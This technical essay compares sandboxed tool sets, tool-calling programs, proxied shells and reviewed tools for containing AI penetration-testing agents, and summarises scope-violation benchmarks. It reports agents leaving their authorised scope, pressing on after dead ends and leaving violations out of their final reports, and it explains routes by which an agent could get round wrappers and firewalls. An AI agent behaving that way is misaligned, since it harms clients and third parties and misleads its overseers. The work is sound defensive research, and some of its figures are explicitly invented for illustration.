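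With invented values of c = 95% and r = 98%, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and all ten steps succeed with probability 0.931^10, or about 49%.

| | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool set, 95% coverage and 98% reliability | 81% | 49% | 24% |
| Shell, 80% reliability | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| Shell, 97% reliability | 91% | 74% | 54% |

The fixed tool set raises the chance of finishing ten steps by 38 percentage points compared with the less reliable shell, but lowers it by 25 points compared with the more reliable one. The tool set is the same in both comparisons, so the effect reverses only because the model got better at writing commands.

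The two arrangements are equal when s = cr, which here is 93.1%. The number of steps doesn't affect this break-even point, only how far apart the two arrangements are on either side of it, so the choice can look unimportant in short challenges but matter a great deal on a real network.

Better models raise s, but they have little effect on c, because they don't add the missing tools, and they can't raise r much when it is already 98%. Even with perfect reliability, 95% coverage limits the fixed set to 0.95^10, or about 60%. To match the shell at 97%, the team would have to raise coverage to about 99% by building tools for four fifths of the steps that currently have none, and those steps are likely to be rare and awkward.

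Retries help the shell more than the fixed set, because an agent can often correct a bad command but can't create a missing tool by trying again. If the agent gets one more attempt at each failed step, with the same chance of success as before, the fixed set finishes ten steps about 60% of the time. Even at 80% reliability per attempt, the shell succeeds on 96% of steps and finishes all ten about 66% of the time.

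That calculation is optimistic for the shell because it assumes that the agent notices each failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. In Incalmo's tests, the shell agent had up to 75 minutes to correct itself and spent most of that time on irrelevant commands. The calculation also counts only whether the agent finishes, so it leaves out the damage that failed attempts can do, such as crashing the client's service.

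Average coverage can also hide large differences between clients. Suppose the 95% figure is an average over two kinds of client. The tools cover every step for clients with standard software, but only 90% of the steps for clients with a lot of in-house software. Without retries, the agent finishes 82% of tests for the first kind and 28% for the second. A company that tests only clients of the first kind would barely notice the gaps in its tools.

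### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Incalmo's result of 37 networks against 3 comes from a 2025 model, and the calculation suggests that such a lead could disappear quickly. On web challenges, much of it already seems to be gone. Deng and colleagues tested five systems, most of which work through a shell. The systems completed 27% to 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with the newer GPT-5. The designs differed less with GPT-5 because many had been built to make up for weaknesses that GPT-5 did not have.

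Peng and colleagues' scores show a similar trend, with an exception. CTFSOLVER has more purpose-built tools than XBow-Comp, which relies more on ordinary commands.

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 |

The lead shrinks with Claude Opus 4.6 and reverses with Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because CTFSOLVER cut Gemini off after a fixed number of rounds when it was close to a solution. The result for GPT-5.2 goes the other way. The relevant measure is therefore how reliably a particular model works in a particular harness, which may not improve with a newer or generally stronger model.

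A stronger model may also make a tool less valuable for exploiting known vulnerabilities. On one challenge, about 57% of the runs got as far as the right published flaw but failed to produce a working attack. CTFSOLVER solved this challenge consistently because it ran stored demonstration scripts against every page it found. The three stronger models in the table also completed it fairly reliably. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing knowledge, although both systems also supplied some stored material.

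The results differ on longer tasks. Both coding agents with a plain terminal scored only 5 points on the hard challenges, which is one success in eight runs. On the five-machine Windows network, the five existing systems that Deng and colleagues tested compromised at most one machine with GPT-4o and at most two with GPT-5. Their own PentestGPT v2 compromised four, but it added planning and memory as well as typed tools. They judge that 79% of the failures on that network would remain with better tools, compared with 32% on the web challenges, because in those failures the agents lost track of what they had found or pursued the wrong lead.

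Incalmo's tools made most of the difference, which seems to conflict with this result, but they also handled much of the record-keeping and route-finding. Both results suggest that an agent attacking a whole network needs help keeping track of what it has found more than it needs additional scanners. An operator could provide that help without a fixed tool set by giving an agent with a shell the same database of discoveries.

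There is less evidence for the newest models on whole networks. In its July 2026 runs, the UK AI Security Institute gave newer models a shell on multi-machine ranges, but the counts from those runs cover unsanctioned actions, not completed attacks, and no agent had a fixed tool set for comparison.

The gap has probably closed for short web tasks and narrowed by an unknown amount for whole networks. Rerunning Incalmo's 40 networks with a 2026 model and a plain shell would resolve much of this uncertainty, especially if the test included a few machines with flaws that no existing tool covers. Until then, operators shouldn't assume that a fixed tool set makes an agent more capable, as it did in 2025, or that it makes the agent helpless. They have to measure the loss again for each model and tool set, and they can recover part of it by letting the agent run code while controlling where that code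 can connect.

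## Arrangements between a fixed tool set and an open shell

A general shell gives an agent two permissions at once, to run its own code and to open network connections. An operator can grant them separately. Four arrangements do this in different ways:

- *Offline interpreter.* The agent has the wrapped tools and an interpreter with no network access.
- *Tool-calling programs.* The agent writes programs that can reach the network only by calling the wrapped tools.
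- *Checked connections.* The agent has an open shell, but every connection goes through a separate checking service.
- *Tools on request.* The agent has a fixed tool set, and a person can review a new tool and add it during the test.

A wrapper provided alongside an ordinary shell can't check what the agent does directly in the shell, so all four need something else to stop the agent from bypassing the wrapper.

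### An offline interpreter

The harness offers the wrapped tools, plus a tool that runs Python or shell commands in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. The wrappers still check every target. The kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks every network connection from the sandbox, so it doesn't need a copy of the scope.

*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a harness that runs shell commands this way. One Linux mechanism limits which files the commands can use, and another stops them from opening network sockets. Before the first call to the model, a test inside the sandbox confirms that the file restrictions work. A penetration-testing harness could also test the network restriction at that point by attempting a connection, and stop if the connection succeeds.

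In *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, the agent's container has no network access. The harness calls the model from outside the container, which would otherwise need a connection to the model's provider.

*InferD* (2026), which describes a decoy AI server for recording attacks, warns that container software changes the machine's firewall directly, so containers start with unrestricted outgoing access that higher-level firewall settings may not block. Its remedy is a kernel rule that drops new outgoing connections from one user account, except those to the machine itself. That exception needs care in a penetration test, because it could let the sandbox reach any other service on the same machine, including one that forwards traffic.

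The agent must be unable to change the sandbox settings, the firewall rule or the wrappers, so it can't have administrator rights on the machine that enforces them.

In return, the agent can search long scan results, decode files, compare hundreds of web pages and adapt a published script, but it can't run that script against the client's system. For the old stock-control program on 192.0.2.31, it could work out the message format and prepare test messages, but it would need a wrapped tool to send them to a checked address and port. Each exchange would take a separate call, as would each of the 300 invoices in the earlier example.

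The main gap is in the files that the sandbox and the wrapped tools share. If a scanner reads its settings from a file that the interpreter can write, that file may contain an address that the wrapper never checked. The wrapper should parse any such settings file and give the tool only the values that pass its check.

### Programs that call the wrapped tools

The sandbox's only opening can be a local channel to the wrappers. The agent's program calls a function, such as a port scan, which sends its arguments through the channel. Outside the sandbox, the wrapper checks the target, runs the tool and returns the result to the program. The procedure of Noumi and colleagues still applies to each call, but the model no longer has to read every result before the next call starts.

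This brings back much of the chaining that an agent loses with separate tools. For the 300 invoices, the agent writes one program with a loop. The wrapper checks each of the 300 requests, and the model reads only a list of the pages that opened.

The sandbox has to enforce the restriction. *ProgAgent* (2026), on training models to combine tools, gives the model a description stating that its code sandbox is the only way to call them. That tells the model how to work but doesn't close any other route. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that work with images, adds three protections around its interpreter:

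- checks that reject forbidden code libraries before a program runs
- limits on files, memory and dangerous requests to the operating system while it runs
- limits on running time and the size of the output

Checking the libraries catches some mistakes early, but it relies on the program's text, which may not show everything the program will do. The wrappers are unavoidable because the kernel blocks network connections.

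The wrapper also has to run as a separate process under a different user account. If the target check were ordinary Python code in the same process as the agent's program, the program could replace the check or edit the scope in memory. The wrapper should also count tool calls toward the budget, because a limit of 100 program runs restricts very little if one run can make 10,000 calls.

The clearest measured benefit of combining tools in code comes from a neighbouring field. Fu, Song and Gao (2026), in *NetAgent*, describe an agent that analyses recorded network traffic with a library of 157 tools, which it combines by writing Python. In one ablation, they replaced code execution with separate tool calls over the same library. The F1 score fell by 26.57 points, from 99.95 to about 73.4. F1 combines precision P, the share of reported attacks that are real, with recall R, the share of real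 attacks that the system finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The task was to detect web attacks in stored traffic, so none of the tools had to contact a target. The result applies to penetration testing only by analogy, in that both jobs can involve long chains of tools with intermediate results too large for a model to read. The ablation may also have removed more than chaining, because NetAgent can write code for operations that its library lacks. Like Incalmo, NetAgent lets its programs use Python's whole standard library, so a version for penetration testing would need a separate block on network connections.

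In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit on office work. They compared several interfaces on simulated jobs at a software company and on professional analysis in banking, consulting and law. The scores are percentages.

| Tasks and model | Separate tool calls | Programs calling the same tools | Open shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
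| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| Professional analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 |

Programs helped in only one of the four comparisons, and the shell scored highest in all four. On the software-company tasks, 65% of program runs reported success, compared with 93% of separate tool calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that handling errors inside a program may be harder for the model.

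The two studies may differ because their tasks needed different amounts of chaining. The programs in the office tasks typically made only about two tool calls each, so they had few steps to save, whereas traffic analysis passes large tables from one tool to the next. If so, a penetration-testing agent would gain a lot on the invoices and almost nothing on the stock-control program, which needs a tool that doesn't exist.

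Tool-calling programs can still do the things that wrappers leave unchecked, and can do them faster. Suppose a program finds a password on one machine and tries it on 50 others. All 50 may be in scope, but the model might not learn whose password it was until after the last attempt. The wrapper should therefore limit which logins a program may use and how many machines it may try them on.

### A shell with checked connections

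In this arrangement, the agent can run Nmap, Python or anything else on its machine, and a service checks its targets at the network level. Something has to force all traffic through that service, which has to compare each destination with the scope.

*Permission Denied* does both on one machine. The agent runs under an ordinary user account, and the proxy that checks its connections belongs to the administrator. A firewall rule tied to the agent's account blocks any connection that bypasses the proxy. Programs the agent starts inherit the same limits. The proxy also checks the address that each permitted name resolves to. Before every run, tests try to bypass the restrictions and confirm that permitted connections still work. The run doesn't start if a restriction isn't working.

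Some penetration-testing scans build their own network packets, which requires administrator rights. *Permission Denied* blocks these scans. An operator who wants to allow them can move the target check to a gateway, a separate machine that forwards the agent's traffic. The agent can then have administrator rights on its own machine, provided it has no login on the gateway and no other link to the network.

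Some model providers offer web search and code execution on their own computers, and traffic from those services never passes through the operator's proxy. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for running coding benchmarks that blocks this route with a relay. By default, the relay forwards only ordinary requests to the model, and it adds the provider's login key itself, so the agent never has the key. Without a similar restriction, a penetration-testing agent could contact a stranger's server from the provider's machines while the gateway recorded only a connection to the provider.

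#### What a connection check can read

Checking a connection reveals its address, but often not the account or the operation. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, point out that at the operating-system level, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. Their system therefore sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts it.

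| Where the check happens | What it can read | What it can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or gateway | Numeric address and port | Account and operation |
| Proxy that leaves web traffic encrypted | Host name and port | Page, account and operation |
| Proxy that opens encrypted web traffic | Method, full web address and contents of the request | What the server will do with the request |
| The same proxy, for other kinds of traffic | Host and port | Account and commands |

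A gateway can allow traffic to app.example.com at 198.51.100.20 on port 443, but it can't distinguish the client's test login from a real customer's. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could replace any login token the agent sends with one for a test account. That would control which account the agent uses, but not which records its requests change.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about messaging services. A firewall can allow the service, but a second filter has to restrict which people the agent may contact through it.

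Decrypting traffic at the proxy also causes problems. The agent's tools must accept the proxy's certificate, and some won't. If the client wants the site's own encryption tested, that needs a separate wrapped tool, because the agent would otherwise be examining the proxy's certificate instead of the site's.

Joos and Pradel use a language model to judge requests that fixed rules don't cover. Such a model might recognise a change to a customer's account, which a list of hosts can't do. In 340 test attacks on a coding agent's environment, their system reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. That is still far too high for the boundary between a client's machines and a stranger's, so fixed code should decide which hosts the agent may contact. The model can refuse additional requests but should never allow one that the code has refused.

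Connections that start on an allowed host bypass the gateway, as they would a wrapper, so a program on 192.0.2.17 could still contact the payroll database. A web application may also fetch a page from another company's server in response to a permitted request. Only controls on the client's side, such as a temporary firewall rule between 192.0.2.17 and 192.0.2.40, can stop these connections.

#### What the restriction costs

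An open shell restores nearly everything a fixed tool set takes away, including unfamiliar protocols and custom scripts, as long as the checking service can carry the traffic. *Permission Denied* gives some idea of the loss, though for coding rather than penetration testing. In that study, twelve agents attempted 82 tasks that were still solvable under the strictest policy.

| Restrictions | Tasks completed |
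|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| Also network, file and further privilege limits | 65.1% |

Losing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, and a separate gateway could leave those rights in place. The network limit may therefore cause only a fairly small loss by itself, although the experiment didn't measure it alone.

Under the strictest policy, agents had at least one connection blocked in 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, and those 500 runs averaged 10.5 blocked connections. Some of these were probably automatic retries by ordinary programs. Retrying matters less here than with a wrapper beside an open shell, because every connection attempt from the agent's machine goes through the same check.

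### Tools added on request

An agent with a fixed tool set can ask for a tool it lacks. It describes the job and may attach code it wrote in an offline interpreter. A person reads the code, puts it behind a wrapper and adds it to the harness's list. The wrapper then checks every call to the tool.

This is the only way to include the stock-control program in the test without giving the agent general network access. The agent drafts a small client for the unfamiliar service. The reviewer fixes the address at 192.0.2.31, limits the size and rate of the messages, and approves that exact version. The harness should store a digest of the approved code and refuse to run anything that doesn't match it. The agent must not be able to edit the tool list, the approved code or the libraries that the code loads.

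Approval shouldn't replace technical limits. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a coding agent whose tool calls each go through a policy check and then an approval check before running in a sandbox. A new penetration-testing tool could similarly run where the kernel allows connections only to 192.0.2.31. If the reviewer missed a line that contacts another host, the connection would fail. The tool could still damage the stock-control program, and the reviewer might not foresee this because what the tool does depends partly on the replies it gets.

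Reviewing tools carefully takes time. Before NetAgent started work, Fu and colleagues checked each of its tools by hand against the paper the tool came from, tested the tool on prepared cases and, where possible, reproduced published results. In the example engagement, which lasts less than two weeks, an expert would spend 24 hours on reviews if the agent requested eight tools and each took three hours. Some of the answers might come too late to be useful.

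Not every tool will be worth the effort put into it. In another of Mak and colleagues' set-ups, agents with a shell could save tools they had written for later tasks. Across both models and both sets of tasks, they created 75 tools and reused only 42. The saved tools produced no detectable gain over the shell alone. An agent without a shell has more to gain from a new tool, but judging by these figures, many requests will probably be for a single job. A reviewer can save time by approving a narrow tool for one host instead of trying to make it safe for every client.

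### What six national agencies recommend

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance covers AI agents in general and includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work, but several of them apply directly to these arrangements.

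The agencies recommend giving an agent only the privileges its task requires and prohibiting it from changing them. They also want authorisation checked at each request, because a decision made at start-up can go out of date. If the client withdraws a machine halfway through a test, the gateway should therefore close existing connections to it as well as refuse new ones.

On isolation, they recommend separate domains for high-risk agents and no write access to logs. An agent with administrator rights on its own machine can edit any log stored there, so the gateway or another machine has to keep the log.

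The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and they say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. Their examples include outgoing network connections, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Nobody could approve every connection in a penetration test, since even a scan of two ports on 16 machines makes at least 32 connection attempts. A workable reading is that a person approves the destinations before the test and any new host or tool during it.

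The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an attack on a live network with a payroll database meets neither condition. An operator who follows the guidance strictly would use agents only on practice systems for now. Anyone who goes ahead with a live test should tell the client about this advice and have someone watching who can stop it.

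### Choosing for three engagements

For the *live client network*, tool-calling programs are the best choice, with new tools added on request. A connection check gives only the host and port for logins, file sharing and other traffic on an internal network. A wrapper can have separate fields for the account and the action, which matter here because the client has forbidden changes to customer accounts. The agent can still write loops over hundreds of pages, and a reviewer can add the stock-control client as a tool if the agent asks for it.

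A gateway behind the wrappers should allow only the addresses in scope, so that an error in a wrapper doesn't immediately send traffic to someone else's system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a similar design for running agents in containers. The sandboxes normally have no outside access, and separate tool servers hold the credentials.

The university test in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* shows why the gateway should be a separate machine. The agent's instructions told it to stay within the listed addresses, but they also gave it passwordless administrator rights on its own machine, so it could have switched off any firewall there. All the machine's outgoing traffic went through a private network tunnel, and the far end would have been a better place for a check.

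On an *isolated training range*, an open shell with a simple gateway makes more sense. The operator owns every machine and can restore it afterwards, so checking each account and operation would add little. The operator also needs to see what the agent can do, and a limited tool set could hide some of its abilities. The gateway should allow the range's addresses and nothing on the internet. The operator can copy tools in beforehand, so the agent doesn't need the open internet access that the UK AI Security Institute gave its agents in July 2026.

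A range can still contain machines that are off limits. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes the instructions for two practice networks. One puts the firewall out of scope, and the other has the agent log in with full rights to a machine that it may use only to reach the attack machine. A written rule is weak protection when the agent has the key to the machine. The harness should log in to that machine itself and keep the key, and the gateway should refuse traffic addressed to the firewall.

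A *bug-bounty programme* is a company's standing public offer to pay for reports of flaws in its systems, under published rules. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* gives an example of a scope that such rules could set: all subdomains of example.com except staging.example.com, and only paths under /api/v2 on api.example.com. An open shell suits this work if a proxy decrypts web traffic and the gateway blocks all other traffic. The proxy can then check the path of each request, which a check on numeric addresses can't do, and limit requests per minute. Being able to write scripts is probably more useful here than on a first test for a new client, because other people may already have tried the standard tools.

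The signed grant in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* can contain a list of permitted URL prefixes, and the proxy can use this list. The proxy should hold requests to doubtful subdomains until a person decides whether to allow them.

The proxy will still allow a request under /api/v2 that contains another customer's number. If the site has the flaw the agent is looking for, the server will return a real person's data. The tester should therefore open two accounts, where the programme allows it, and have the proxy accept only those two customer numbers. This works for requests that carry the number in a known place, and someone has to find those places before the agent starts.

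## Testing scope and capability together

After choosing an arrangement, an operator still has to measure both how often the agent leaves scope and how much of the work it finishes, because either figure alone can mislead. A weak agent may stay in scope only because it never gets far enough to leave, and a strong one may finish every task by ignoring the client's terms. ScopeBench (Caldwell et al., September 2026) measures both, but it compares models in a single harness, not different arrangements.

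### How ScopeBench proves or estimates a violation

The benchmark has 30 web-security tasks, each in its own isolated environment. The agent has to recover a flag, a secret string that changes every run. As in the helpdesk task, the flag is always out of scope, and no permitted action leads to it.

Each of the eight models attempted each task nine times, for a total of 2,160 runs. In three of the nine attempts, the instructions said that no scope restrictions applied. A model's raw capability is the share of its 90 unscoped runs that recovered the flag. The other six attempts used the same environment and goal but added a scope, stated in a casual message for three and in a formal brief with headed sections for the other three.

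In the 1,440 scoped runs, submitting the flag proves that the agent crossed the boundary, unless the builders accidentally left a permitted route to the flag. To guard against this, they audit each task and replay one known violation and one known permitted run.

An agent that doesn't submit the flag may have stayed in scope, or it may have entered a forbidden system and found nothing there. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, therefore judges the remaining runs by searching the full record of tool calls. It has a list, hidden from the agent, of the forbidden hosts, accounts and operations, but not the identity of the model it is judging. To report a violation, it must cite a specific call and the term that the call broke.

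The flag test found 227 violations and the judge found another 331, for a total of 558, or 39% of the scoped runs. In 46 of the judge's cases, the flag appeared in a tool's output but the agent never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had left scope and then look for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. On a real test, this recognition would come too late for the client, because the agent would already have read the data.

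The judge makes mistakes, mostly by reporting violations in permitted runs. Caldwell and colleagues first compared it with the majority view of five human annotators on 100 runs. It identified all 74 violations but also reported violations in 9 of the 26 permitted runs. The team had access to all 100 runs while developing the judge, so one expert then labelled 100 new runs in which the agent hadn't submitted the flag. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 violations the judge had reported and found none in the 50 runs it had cleared. If the same 72% of the judge's 331 cases are real, the total number of runs with violations falls from 558 to about 465, or 32% of the scoped runs.

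The ScopeBench judge reached an F1 score of 0.94 on the annotators' 100 runs. The team's earlier judge, PentestJudge, reached 0.83 against human experts with the best model that Caldwell and colleagues tried, but it had to answer a wider range of questions, including how thorough and how stealthy the agent had been.

### Capability and adherence by model

Scope adherence is the share of scoped runs without a violation. The last column corrects it for the judge's tendency to flag too much.

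| Model | Raw capability | Scope adherence | Corrected adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% | 83.5% |

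Opus 4.8 was both more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and twice as likely to stay in scope, so an operator doesn't necessarily have to choose between capability and staying in scope. Most of the other differences in adherence are less certain, because with only 30 tasks, the 95% interval for a model is typically about 25 points wide, and many of the intervals overlap.

Trinity has the highest adherence, but it could complete only 12% of the tasks even without restrictions. According to the judge, it still crossed the boundary in 16 runs without getting the flag. The correction for false alarms removes all 16, because the judge reported crossings in 9.3% of Trinity's remaining runs, which is below its false-alarm rate of 9.5% across all models. This probably undercounts Trinity's crossings, since the false-alarm rate may differ from model to model.

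An operator also cannot infer adherence to a scope from how much task completion falls when the scope is added. For Opus 4.8, the share of runs that submitted the flag fell from 81.1% to 9.4%, so the model appears to obey almost perfectly. But counting the violations the judge found raises its violation rate to 30%.

Averaged over all the models, violations were 0.4 percentage points less common with the casual message than with the formal one, a difference well within chance. An operator should still write the scope clearly, but can't expect formal headings to prevent violations.

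### Why these rates overstate ordinary use

On a real test, an honest report that a flaw could not be confirmed is acceptable. ScopeBench's tasks have no permitted route to the goal, so Caldwell and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for tasks that do have such a route.

An experiment on other kinds of work supports this. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave five models simulated jobs such as managing mailboxes and databases. Each job could be done by permitted means, but a forbidden action was also available. When the agent's context contained the original limits, none of 250 runs across ten kinds of job ended in a violation. When a summary of earlier work replaced the history and left out the limits, 62% did. These rates aren't directly comparable with ScopeBench's, because they count only actions that had an effect, while ScopeBench also counts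 requests that fail.

The result is less reassuring for long tests, because a harness that summarises old messages may drop the scope along with them. Ying and colleagues found that summarising was harmless if the summary kept the limits. The harness should therefore restore the scope after every summary instead of relying on the model to copy it.

Instructions to keep going also make agents break rules more often. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that, like ScopeBench's, the agent could finish only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule, agents broke it in 4.7% of runs, rising to 8.5% when the harness told them to finish the task and made them continue each time they stopped. When the rule was in an internal document instead, the rates were 32.2% and 43.6%. In nearly all of these cases, the agent had opened the relevant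 part of the document first.

The rates for user-stated rules are far below ScopeBench's 39%, so a dead end doesn't always lead to frequent violations. The two studies use different models, tasks and scoring, and it isn't clear from them which difference matters most. An operator can apply these results by putting the scope in the agent's instructions rather than in an attached file, and by testing with the same "keep going" messages that the real harness sends.

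ScopeBench's format could bias its results in either direction. Asking for a flag makes the task look like a hacking game, and a model that recognises this might be more careful than usual because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it assumes nothing is at stake.

### Which violations a target check could decide

Caldwell and colleagues list 11 task families with an example of each, but don't sort them by whether a wrapper could stop the violation. The classification below is a separate analysis based mainly on the family names and examples, so individual tasks may belong in a different row.

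| Could a target check decide it? | Task families (number of tasks) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Internal administration sites (4), moving to another host (2) | The forbidden place has its own name or address |
| Sometimes | Object storage (2), hidden pages (2), making the server fetch a forbidden address (2), misuse of signed login tokens (2) | The check would have to read the full web address or search the contents of the request |
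| No | Role escalation (5), another customer's data (3), side effects of a workflow (3), file privileges (2), configuration files (3) | The host is permitted, and the violation depends on the account, the data or the operation |

By this count, a check on hosts and addresses could often enforce scope in 6 of the 30 tasks, and a more detailed check might do so in up to 14. The other 16 need a control on accounts or operations. Even in those first six, the check can fail, because the agent may move to another host from a machine it has already taken over.

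A team that added target checks to its tools and reran ScopeBench might therefore see only a modest improvement, even if every check worked perfectly. All 30 tasks are about web applications, where many forbidden things are on the permitted host. The checks could help more in a test of a client's whole network, where wrong addresses are likely to account for more of the violations.

### Comparing four arrangements

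Caldwell and colleagues propose keeping the model fixed and varying the controls around it, including a restricted tool set. They didn't run that comparison, and nobody seems to have published one by December 2026. Lee and colleagues cite ScopeBench, but they varied the agent's persistence and the position of the rule, not the agent's tools. Peng and colleagues' comparison of 30 tools with 115 predates ScopeBench and measured only performance. Such results might appear on ScopeBench's live leaderboard before they appear in a paper.

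Until then, operators have to run the comparison themselves. A reasonable comparison would include an open shell restricted only by instructions, wrappers plus a shell, a fixed tool set, and the intermediate arrangement the operator is most likely to use, such as tool-calling programs.

The test should run on a practice network that the operator owns. Some runs will leave scope, especially in the arrangement that relies only on instructions, so a separate gateway must keep all four arrangements off the internet and away from the operator's other systems.

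Everything except the tools should stay the same, including the model version, the instructions, the time limit and the number of attempts. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) followed this approach by running the same coding agents with three sets of tools. One agent had no setting to disable an editing tool, so the experimenters forbade it in the instructions. The agent rarely used the tool, but a scope test shouldn't depend on the agent's compliance. If the shell is still available in the fixed-tool-set runs, those runs also become a test of whether the agent obeys instructions.

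#### Choosing the tasks

Dead ends test the agent under the greatest pressure, but they can't show whether it finishes work by permitted means. The operator could write 30 tasks in three equal groups: dead ends, tasks with both a permitted and a forbidden route, and ordinary tasks that give the agent no reason to go out of scope. A few should run long enough for the harness to summarise the agent's history. Others should need something the fixed tool set lacks, like the client for the old stock-control program on 192.0.2.31. Without these, the comparison will miss the main drawback of removing the shell.

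The range should also contain out-of-scope hosts that the tester owns. For the example engagement, these decoys could be:

- a copy of the payroll database at 192.0.2.40, one digit away from a permitted machine
- a backup server whose password is in a configuration file on 192.0.2.17
- a payment site to which app.example.com redirects visitors

Each decoy logs every connection it receives, so the operator has evidence of a violation that doesn't depend on the wrappers or on a judge. Nobody else's machine is at risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, US government agencies similarly suggested in October 2026 that companies that train and evaluate advanced AI place canaries, which serve as alarms, to detect agents that have gone beyond their intended limits.

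Decoys can't detect a forbidden change on a permitted host. To catch one, the operator can save a copy of the application's customer accounts before each run and compare it with the accounts afterwards. Lee and colleagues score their tasks similarly, using code to check the tools' audit logs and the server's final state. Checking with code is cheaper than using a judge and gives the same answer every time, but it catches only changes the operator thought to look for.

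#### Counting attempts and effects

The operator should count out-of-scope attempts separately from out-of-scope actions that take effect, meaning those that reach an out-of-scope host or make a forbidden change. The first count measures the agent's behaviour, and the second measures the agent and wrapper together. Under ScopeBench's rule, a call may count as a violation even if a wrapper refuses it, so the wrapper might not improve the agent's score however many calls it blocks. Under the rule that Ying and colleagues use, an agent that tried to reach the payroll database in every run would have no violations if the wrapper blocked every attempt.

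Suppose the agent attempts each of the 30 tasks five times in each arrangement, with the scope stated. That gives 150 runs per arrangement. It can finish only the 20 tasks with a permitted route, so there are 100 chances to complete a task within scope. These results are invented:

| Arrangement | Runs with an out-of-scope attempt (of 150) | Runs where one took effect (of 150) | Tasks completed within scope (of 100) |
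|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| Wrappers plus a shell | 40 | 22 | 71 |
| Fixed tool set | 36 | 9 | 50 |
| Tool-calling programs | 38 | 9 | 64 |

In this example, the agent behaves about equally well in all four arrangements, but the controls stop different numbers of its attempts. In each of the last two rows, the violations in the nine runs could all be changes to customer accounts, which a target check would allow. If so, removing more tools at random wouldn't help, and the operator would need a control on the account or the operation.

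The 14 extra completions with tool-calling programs are about twice the standard error calculated for independent runs. The runs aren't independent because each task appears five times, so the evidence is weaker than a difference of two standard errors would usually be. The operator should compare the arrangements task by task to see whether the advantage comes from many tasks or only a few.

Each arrangement also needs unscoped runs, with the wrappers' rule widened to cover the whole practice range. In these runs, the drop in completed tasks from the shell to the fixed tool set shows the effect of the missing tools. Any further drop after the scope is restored comes from the restriction. Nobody should do unscoped runs on a client's network.

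### Finding actions that no wrapper checked

The operator can find actions missing from the wrappers' log by comparing it with the gateway's record of every network connection. For each connection, a program looks for an allowed wrapper call with the same destination and port that was running at the time. If it finds none, the connection may have bypassed the wrappers.

The agent's own summary can't replace the gateway's record, because Lee and colleagues found that final reports often failed to disclose violations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and relying on logs from the receiving systems.

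Suppose that during one run with wrappers and a shell, the gateway records 1,240 connections. The program matches 1,180 of them to allowed calls and leaves 60, or about 5%, unmatched. A person looks into those 60:

| Destination | Connections | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's time and update servers | 22 | The operating system made them without the agent |
| 192.0.2.17, after an exploit call had returned | 20 | The wrapped tool was still running in the background |
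| 192.0.2.10 | 14 | The agent ran its own script from the shell, in scope |
| 192.0.2.40 | 4 | The same script contacted the payroll decoy, out of scope |

Only the last 18 connections are unmediated actions by the agent, and only four of those are scope violations. The other 14, to 192.0.2.10, broke no rule, but they matter because nothing would have stopped the script if the address had been wrong. The 20 connections to 192.0.2.17 would match the wrapper's log if it also recorded when each background job ended.

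Matching can also miss unmediated actions. If the agent's script contacts 192.0.2.17 on port 443 while a wrapped scan is probing that port, the program will attribute both connections to the scan. To avoid this, the operator can run the wrapped tools on a separate machine with its own address. Every connection from the shell's address is then unmediated, whatever the time or destination.

A person can test the method before relying on it by making 20 known connections from the shell, some of them during a wrapped scan, and checking that all 20 come up as unmatched. If only 17 do, the program will miss some of the agent's connections too. It is also useful to look for allowed scans with no connections in the network record, which suggest that the recorder has stopped or that some traffic takes another path.

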